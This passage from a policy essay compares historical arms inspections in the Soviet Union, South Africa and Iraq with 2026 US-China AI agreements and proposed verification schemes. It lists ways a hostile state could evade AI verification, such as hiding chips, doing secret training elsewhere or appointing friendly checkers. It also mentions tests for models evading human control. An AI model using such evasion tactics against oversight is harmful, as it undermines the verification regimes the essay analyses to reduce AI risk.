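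Suppose that in good times 40% of cooperative leaders and 5% of hostile ones would make deep cuts. An observer who initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a leader is cooperative should raise that to 84% after seeing the cuts. If a crisis would push 90% of cooperative leaders and 45% of hostile ones to make the same cuts, the observer should raise it only to 57%. The cuts weaken an attacker just as much in either case, but those made in a crisis are weaker evidence of what the leader wants.

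Economic weakness explains the troop cuts better than it explains the inspections. A government saves money by discharging half a million soldiers, but it saves almost nothing by letting foreigners watch an exercise, unless a treaty that lets it spend less requires this. A shortage of money also does not explain why Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Kydd's reading therefore explains concessions that the economic one does not, even if the crisis made Gorbachev more willing to take the risk.

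Gorbachev's openness was also selective. His government was still running the biological weapons programme that British and American visitors glimpsed in January 1991, so its candour about missiles and exercises did not show what it was doing in secret laboratories. The hardest test of his restraint would have been whether it lasted once the Soviet Union recovered its strength, but the country broke up in December 1991.

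### South Africa opens its files

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons under apartheid. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, decided to dismantle them and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Pauly (2025) shows in *The Art of Coercion* that the government originally planned to admit that it had enriched uranium to weapons grade, but never that it had made weapons. Technicians melted down the last of the bomb uranium and returned it to the civilian nuclear agency about ten days before the country signed an agreement in September 1991 to let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

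On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told South Africa's parliament about the nuclear weapons and opened the programme's sites and records. Stumpf (1995), the official who supervised the dismantling, writes that inspectors had a standing invitation to go anywhere at any time, "within reason". In September the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported 22 missions with more than 150 inspections, and access to every facility its team had asked to visit.

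South Africa had given up its weapons before any inspector came, so openness put less at risk than the weapons program, which had cost less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million when Stumpf wrote. Officials had still seen inspectors blow up Iraqi nuclear facilities after the 1991 Gulf War, and Pauly reports that they feared similar treatment if they confessed. They also wanted to protect the weapon designs. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections by former inspectors, the team leader says that South Africa let him and one colleague see the design papers. He chose a Norwegian whose Dutch helped him read Afrikaans, and the two spent about four days in a vault comparing the documents with the surviving bomb parts.

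A hostile government that had kept a bomb might still have let inspectors in, but it would have had to pass an audit. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small enriched part and a large depleted part. If the two don't add up to what went in, some material may be missing. The inspectors could check this only because the plant's staff had broken the rules by keeping 15 years of operating records. Forensic laboratories dated samples of the paper and ink, and the inspectors reconstructed the plant's output with hand calculators.

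The audit was imprecise and slow. Inspectors first found apparent gaps, which they later attributed largely to uncertain measurements. Much of the unaccounted material was probably in thousands of waste drums. According to Pauly, the IAEA took until 2010 to establish that no significant quantity was missing. A hostile state would have run a considerable risk of exposure under such an audit, but its neighbours might have trusted it for years before it was caught.

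The day after the speech, the CIA's *South Africa* (1993) judged that press reports and outside scrutiny had probably forced de Klerk to make the announcement, but called it an apparent "good-faith effort to come clean". The leader of the inspection team recalls that South Africa had far more enriched uranium than its research reactor could need, and that the inspection agency would have had to say so if de Klerk had not. De Klerk's confession is therefore weaker evidence of benign intent than the access South Africa then gave inspectors.

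De Klerk's motives also had little to do with reassuring a rival. Pauly mentions the racist fear of leaving nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government and the wish to escape sanctions. President Bush lifted the main American sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT. Stumpf stresses that the threat to the country's borders had eased, which made the weapons unnecessary.

South Africa's later conduct showed that outsiders who trusted it were right. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes that the country joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, in 1995 and took a leading part in the 1996 treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. By then, however, Nelson Mandela was president, and his government was not the one that had first accepted inspections.

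### Iraq and the cheater's dilemma

Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors in November 2002, after nearly four years and under threat of invasion. They made about 300 visits to more than 230 sites in the first 60 days. Hans Blix, who led them, told the United Nations Security Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had given access to every site the inspectors wanted to see, promptly in all but one case. He also complained that Iraq had not answered questions about its old stocks of anthrax and nerve agent. UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) began with the cooperation, while RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, began with the failings and quoted Blix's view that Iraq had not reached "a genuine acceptance" of disarmament.

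By mid-February the inspectors had taken about 300 chemical and biological samples. In UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003), Blix says they had begun destroying about 50 litres of mustard gas, and that experts had found that one type of missile could exceed the permitted range of 150 kilometres. He adds that his team did not know "every cave and corner". The United States and its allies invaded in March. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological agents when American troops reached Baghdad.

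The American government was right to give Iraq little credit for letting inspectors in under threat of invasion. The inspectors then found no hidden weapons, which was better evidence, but that did not persuade the government either.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) traces the problem to 1991. Once Iraq had lied about its weapons, it could not get sanctions lifted by denying everything, but each new admission also made relief less likely, because it proved that earlier statements had been false. Iraq's leaders also struggled to control their officials. Pauly, who builds on this account, explains that subordinates hesitated to make even authorised disclosures for fear of angering Saddam Hussein.

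Iraq had made matters worse by disarming in secret. In 1991 it destroyed most of its undeclared weapons along with the records, so it later had no convincing proof of what it had destroyed. Pauly describes how Iraq hid surviving documents about using up and destroying its missile propellant, because they would have revealed that it had also made one of the propellant's ingredients itself. At its centrifuge laboratory, workers stripped the building, dug up the topsoil and built a replica without traces of enriched uranium.

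In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a leading figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq responded by leaving boxes of documents in a henhouse on his farm and hinting that inspectors should look there. In a later review, the CIA concluded that Iraq was really trying to come clean while saving face. But at the time, the documents revealed more extensive work on biological weapons than outsiders had suspected, which strengthened their view of Iraq as a skilled deceiver. Time quotes the CIA's admission that "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" had seemed to confirm that Iraq could hide its programmes.

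In the model, past concealment makes the receiver think inspectors are less likely to find anything hidden. Suppose an official in early 2003 put the probability that Iraq had disarmed at 0.2. If the official thought inspectors would miss hidden stocks 30% of the time, two months without a find would raise this probability to 0.45. With a miss rate of 90%, it would rise only to 0.22. A state known for hiding things well therefore gains little from a clean inspection, even if it opens many sites.

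The Bush administration may not have weighed the evidence even in this way. In April 2002 the president told an interviewer he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go". Shortly before the war he gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, but according to Pauly he privately intended to invade even if Saddam left. Pauly concludes that Iraq probably could not have avoided the attack. He also thinks Braut-Hegghammer's account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement, since the Americans had long given Iraq little reason to expect that openness would be rewarded. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations. Saddam told advisers that his choice was between "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in 1998 he stopped cooperating.

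The invaders were wrong about the weapons. Iraq had disarmed under pressure by 2003, but it remained hostile, and The Foreign Service Journal confirms that Saddam still expected to rebuild his arsenal later. The inspections could support the claim that Iraq had disarmed but had almost no bearing on whether it was still hostile.

### What the cases have in common

No state in these cases reassured its rival simply by agreeing to inspections. American officials took Khrushchev's offer as a bargaining position and doubted Gorbachev until he withdrew troops. They believed de Klerk after he had destroyed the weapons, and dismissed Iraq's acceptance altogether. Each state also had a reason other than goodwill to accept inspections, such as rivalry with China, a failing economy or the threat of war. Governments rarely admit a rival's inspectors without such a reason, so goodwill will seldom be the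 only possible explanation for an acceptance.

South Africa and Iraq had both lied about their weapons programs. In 1977, when satellites revealed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, South Africa promised the United States that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, and then built them. Both countries later destroyed their weapons in secret, along with many documents. Inspectors still came to trust South Africa, though not Iraq, so a record of deceit does not by itself make openness useless.

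One difference is that South Africa still had the production records that let inspectors check its story. Another is that its politics were visibly changing, with Mandela's release and the end of apartheid, while Saddam remained in power. Foreign governments also wanted South Africa's transition to succeed. The cases can't show which difference mattered most.

These cases also suggest that a state that wants others to accept inspections has to reward them for doing so. After the Kalahari crisis, South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about their bomb programme. An official who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." Saddam Hussein reached much the same conclusion in the 1990s.

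Four cases cannot support much more than this. They are famous and have unusually good records, including captured Iraqi tapes, so they may differ from the many quiet inspections that nobody studies. The United States was the main receiver in all four. The cases are also not independent, since South African officials decided what to reveal partly by watching Iraq. None involves a cooperative state that refused inspections and later proved harmless, and without such a case nobody can estimate how misleading refusals are. Inspectors never made the visits Khrushchev offered, and the governments of Gorbachev and de Klerk lost power too soon for anyone to learn what they would have done from a position of strength.

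The main difference from AI is that these inspectors were looking for things they could count or detect, such as missiles, uranium and the tremor from an explosion. Even so, accounting for the uranium of a small, cooperative country took nearly two decades. AI inspectors could count chips, but the count would not show what the chips had computed, and a trained model can be copied without anything going missing from an inventory. Training logs could serve the same purpose as South Africa's operating records, but inspectors could not check their age by dating the ink, so a state that hopes to prove its honesty later would need to make the logs tamper-resistant before training begins.

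## What states have accepted on AI, and what stronger checks would show

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly agreed to let the other watch it train or test an AI model. The two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. A hostile state could have agreed to all of this about as easily as a cooperative one. Researchers and companies have proposed stronger checks, and a rival could learn much more about a state's intent from a few of them.

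### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US-China talks on AI grew out of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments. In September the two governments included a dialogue on AI in their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tariffs were on the same agenda, so either government may have agreed to discuss AI partly for the sake of trade.

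Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two countries also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported both agreements but called the technology AI.

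Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has said publicly what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that they also have not said who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent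 says* (2026).

The Chinese account of the meeting is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days later neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

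None of these official accounts mentions foreign observers. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) doesn't mention them either, though it reports that Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI. The governments may have discussed observers in private, but the American side has given little sign of wanting them. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

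### How little these agreements reveal

The military pledge would hardly hinder a state that was planning an attack, because a human can order a surprise attack as easily as a defensive strike. The state's rival also cannot see whether an officer weighed an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of Chinese resistance before the statement, so Beijing evidently saw some disadvantage in making it. But MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and negotiated only when and how to say so. On that reading, the statement showed that neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and they could agree on that even if they remained hostile to each other.

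Agreeing to a dialogue reveals about as little. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that both governments may have reasons to talk but do nothing, such as wanting to appear responsible or to delay binding rules. A state can also send the wrong people. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Suppose 98% of cooperative states and 95% of hostile ones would agree to a dialogue. A receiver that initially puts the probability that a state is cooperative at 0.40 should then raise it only to 0.41.

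The incident channel could become more informative once the two sides use it. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the American defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. If a government promptly reported an accident its rival could not have discovered, that would be better evidence of good faith than agreeing to the channel was, though it would still mostly show that the government wants to avoid accidents.

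IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two countries also consult each other and review each incident afterwards. This would be riskier for a hostile state, since questions about an accident might reveal the project in which it happened. But the state could avoid the questions by not reporting the accident.

The Carnegie Endowment says research on frontier AI safety is well established in the United States but newer in China. If the two countries shared test methods, the United States would therefore probably give away more know-how and China would learn more, whatever either intended.

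China's willingness to talk may also depend on its position in the AI race. In May Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, a Chinese lead may end the talks.

### Tests among allies and Britain's proposal

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, already work together. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. An international network of institutes was launched that November to develop shared approaches to testing. China was not among its initial members.

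Joint tests between allies are technically useful but reveal almost nothing about intent. Suppose Britain already thinks there is a 98% chance that the United States is cooperative. Even if a cooperative state is six times as likely to accept a test as an uncooperative one, American acceptance raises that chance only to 99.7%. The company that hands over the model also bears much of the burden. The same test would be more informative between rivals, but the United States has been moving away from giving China access. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

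Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

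How much signing reveals about a government's intent will depend on how "independent" is defined. If each country can appoint its own checkers, a hostile government can choose an agency that will never look at its military work, and signing will reveal little more than joining a dialogue does. Signing will be much better evidence of benign intent if the checkers come from other countries and can visit places the host did not suggest. An American refusal would be hard to interpret in either case, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so even a cooperative American government might well refuse on principle.

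### What researchers and developers propose

In a paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Site visits and staff interviews would be oversight-based, a zero-knowledge proof about a training run would be proof-based, and a recorder on a data centre's network connection would be infrastructure-based.

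A hostile state can evade each of these checks more easily if it faces only one. In the original model, it gains 8 − 40d from accepting, where d is the chance of exposure. Suppose interviews would expose its project 15% of the time, and avoiding the recorder would require a separate site, which reduces its gain by 4. It would gain 2 with interviews alone and 4 with the recorder alone, so it would accept either. With both, it would lose 2, so it would refuse. This assumes that the two checks together reduce a cooperative state's payoff by no more than the original 6.

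The paper shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on how to describe the problem, but not that either government would accept a check. It says that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and work with the authorities and industry, and that both countries should be able to trust the verification research itself.

American developers have asked their government for help with such tools. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling how fast the frontier of automated AI development advances. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that efforts to keep AI under control need time above all, and that the United States and China can help provide it.

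Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the subject, lists three claims that such tools might check:

- A group of chips is running finished models and is not training new ones.
- The model in use is the one that passed certain tests.
- A training run is following the agreed code and data.

The company is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system copies network traffic and repeats some of the computing to see whether the results match. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is running a trial in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures.

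The developers' request reveals little about American intentions, because a government that wanted to dominate China could also pay for this research. A developer would give stronger evidence of its own intentions by letting a hostile team test the equipment on one of its working clusters. Washington would do so by letting Chinese engineers help design equipment and then installing it in American data centres.

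Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further, proposing an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until people can develop superintelligence safely. Tracking AI chips would help verify compliance. A state that still hoped to win the race would have to hide a large number of chips.

A cooperative state would also have much to lose by accepting checks, because its progress would slow and the other side might cheat. Kimmel thinks that China may see such proposals as a covert way to contain its rise, and that it is reluctant to offer the transparency arms control requires. If so, China might refuse even if it has no hostile plans.

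### Confidence first or proof first

American and Chinese commentators disagree about where to begin. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange between technical experts. Each government would share what it knows and do what it thinks sensible at home, whatever the other does. They would consider red lines and limits on releasing models only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust.

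Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues instead in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that checks should come before trust. Dong points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections rather than waiting for trust, and calls for AI checks that are continuous, independent and jointly designed. Dong also accuses Washington of using the language of AI safety to protect American firms, and concedes that a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification would do little to reassure Washington.

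The Brookings approach is easier to start and could prevent accidents. But a hostile government would also take part, so years of friendly meetings might leave each side almost as unsure of the other's aims as before. Dong is right that states that wait for trust may wait forever, but the history is more complicated than the article suggests. In 1963 the superpowers could not agree on inspections, and by the time they signed the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet reforms had already begun to change American opinion.

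A small poll by Kimmel suggests that progress would be hard. He asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic. Kimmel found the participants largely through his own contacts, so the poll is a rough guide at best.

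The two approaches are compatible as long as nobody confuses what they achieve. Experts could start exchanging test methods now while engineers from both countries work on verification. American officials could also propose a check that meets Dong's three conditions. The Chinese government might well refuse, since Dong does not speak for it, but American officials would learn more from its reply than from another general discussion.

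### The arrangements in order

The table ranks the arrangements from least to most revealing, assuming a state accepts each in its usual form. The order near the bottom is uncertain and depends on the details.

| Arrangement | Cost to a cooperative state | Extra cost to a hostile state | Easiest way to accept it cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge on humans in military decisions (reported) | Almost none | Almost none | Have an officer approve whatever the AI recommends |
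| Dialogue (agreed) | Officials' time | Almost none | Send people who can discuss only general principles |
| Exchange of test methods (expected) | Some know-how | Almost none | Share what is already public |
| Incident channel (agreed) | Embarrassment, and hints about weaknesses | Slight, if an accident involves a secret project | Decide that the accident does not count |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Depends on the text | Slight, unless foreigners do the checking | Appoint a friendly domestic checker |
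| Joint tests of a released model (done among allies) | Staff time and some test methods | Slight | Keep the more dangerous model back |
| Proofs about declared training runs (in research) | Extra computing | Slight | Do the secret work elsewhere |
| Devices on all chips at declared sites (in pilots) | Delay and security risks | Considerable, as secret work must move | Leave some chips out of the inventory |
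| Training limits with chip tracking (proposed) | Slower progress | Large, as it must stop or hide many chips | Build up a secret stock before the count |
| Short-notice access to sites the rival chooses (not on offer) | Risk to commercial and military secrets | Very large | Delay the visits and dispute the terms |

Everything the two governments have agreed to or say they expect falls in the first four rows. But a receiver should not simply demand the check in the last row, because most cooperative states would refuse it today and the receiver would learn little from the refusal.

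### Climbing in steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to move from easy steps to hard ones, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction (GRIT). In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he advised a state to announce a small friendly act in advance, invite its rival to reciprocate, and carry out the act on schedule whether or not the rival does. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes a slightly larger step. The state keeps its ability to defend itself throughout. If the rival exploits a step, the state resists firmly enough to undo the gain, then resumes the sequence.

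In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not either. The partial test ban followed within two months. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, since it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous year, and a hostile government could have made the same pledge. It may still have helped bring about the ban by making it easy for Moscow to respond.

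For AI, a sequence might begin with shared test methods and end with visits to sites that the rival chooses. The table gives invented acceptance rates for four steps, and the starting belief is 0.40. Each row's rates apply only to states that accepted every earlier step.

| Step | Cooperative states that accept | Hostile states that accept | Belief after acceptance | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
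| Shared test methods | 95% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Observed tests on a released model | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Observers at a live training run | 75% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Short-notice access to sites the rival chooses | 60% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.35 |

**Shared test methods.** Each government gives the other a method for detecting one dangerous ability, such as evading human control, along with the results of using it on an old model. Agreeing to this shows little except that the sender takes the risk seriously. Refusing such an easy step looks bad, but before drawing conclusions, officials should check whether the real reason is a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan. The receiver should return a method of similar value. Either side should stop if it gets only published papers, or if the other starts asking how to train models instead of how to test them.

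**Observed tests on a released model.** Foreign observers watch a developer repeat its pre-release tests on a model that is already on the market, and compare the new scores with the original ones. The two countries would be making different concessions. Anyone can download almost all of China's models, so Beijing gives up nothing by letting Americans test one unless observers can also watch the developer's own staff and read the original records.

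The receiver should open one of its own released models on the same terms. The observers can compare digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that they are testing the version the public uses, and they should stop if the host won't allow the comparison. A refusal may come from a company protecting its test methods, so the receiver should ask whether the government was involved.

**Observers at a live training run.** The two sides choose the run before it starts, and the observers follow it from the first day to the final tests. A hostile state can do its secret work elsewhere, so in this example half of hostile states accept. Accepting still carries some risk, because the observers will spend weeks among engineers who may know about other projects.

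Reciprocity is hardest at this stage because the country with the better training methods loses more. Both countries could admit a team from a neutral country that reports only whether the run followed the agreed plan. The receiver should not treat a refusal as strong evidence of bad intent, because more than a quarter of the states that refuse at this stage are cooperative. The observers should leave if they can never speak to an engineer without a supervisor present, and the host should end the visit if it catches them collecting training methods.

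Under short-notice access, each side must accept the same small number of inspections a year, with, say, 48 hours' notice. The inspecting side picks the sites and must be able to pick ones the host never declared as AI sites. The host may cover equipment unrelated to AI if it gives inspectors another way to answer their question.

This is the first step that most hostile states would avoid. If a state accepts it, and visits with a 30% chance of finding a hidden project find nothing, the receiver's belief that the state is benign rises further, from 0.86 to 0.89. A refusal lowers it to 0.35, not far below where it began. After a refusal, the receiver has reason to withhold trust but no proof that the sender lied. It should offer to continue with the earlier steps, and should suspend the sequence if the sender blocks several visits without offering an alternative. If inspectors find a hidden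 project, the receiver should withdraw its concessions at once.

Of 100 states that begin the sequence, 40 are cooperative and 60 hostile. About 15 cooperative states and 3 hostile ones complete it, so around 25 cooperative states drop out. Negotiators could keep more of them in by protecting secrets better, as long as this did not make the last step safe for a hostile state.

The numbers also show a weakness in Osgood's method for judging intent. His early steps are meant to be safe, so a hostile state can take them too. If it knows the whole plan, it can accept the first three steps, collect whatever rewards they bring and refuse the fourth. The early steps are still worth taking because inspectors need practice and each side needs to learn how the other keeps its records. But the receiver should answer them only with similar steps, and save larger concessions until the evidence justifies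 them.

### The cost of relaxing too early

In the model, the receiver gains 5 if it relaxes and the other state is benign, and loses 15 if it relaxes and the other state is not. Relaxing therefore has a positive expected value only when the receiver believes the probability of benign intent is above 0.75. The table shows the receiver's average result if it relaxes after each acceptance.

| Last step accepted | Belief | Average result of relaxing |
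|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | 0.41 | −6.7 |
| Observed tests on a released model | 0.44 | −6.2 |
| Observers at a live training run | 0.54 | −4.1 |
| Short-notice access | 0.86 | +2.1 |

A government could easily make this mistake because weak signals look impressive when they come in a row. By the third step, newspapers would have shown foreign observers in two countries' laboratories, and officials who had spent years on the talks would want to call them a success. If the receiver treated each of the three acceptances as twice as likely to come from a cooperative state as from an uncooperative one, it would put the probability that the other state is cooperative at 0.84 and relax, when that probability should be only 0.54.

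Relaxing can also make later checks less informative. A receiver that feels reassured may move spies and analysts to other work. Inspectors would then have fewer leads like the defector's account that guided visitors to Soviet biological laboratories in 1991. If this lowered the chance of exposure from 25% to 15%, a hostile state in the original model would gain 2 by accepting a check instead of losing 2. It would then accept checks it would once have refused, and the receiver might take this as further proof of good intent.

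The receiver can trust the sender partially. A small concession that gains 1 if the sender is cooperative and loses 1 if it is hostile is worth making once the receiver thinks the probability that the sender is cooperative is above 0.5, which happens after the third step in the example. Agreeing on such thresholds before the talks begin helps, because nobody yet has a success to defend.

In November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington's caution was reasonable, because Beijing had accepted nothing that would distinguish a cooperative government from a hostile one. But keeping every restriction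 no matter what Beijing accepted would be a mistake, because a cooperative Chinese government would then have no reason to make the sacrifices that could show its intentions.
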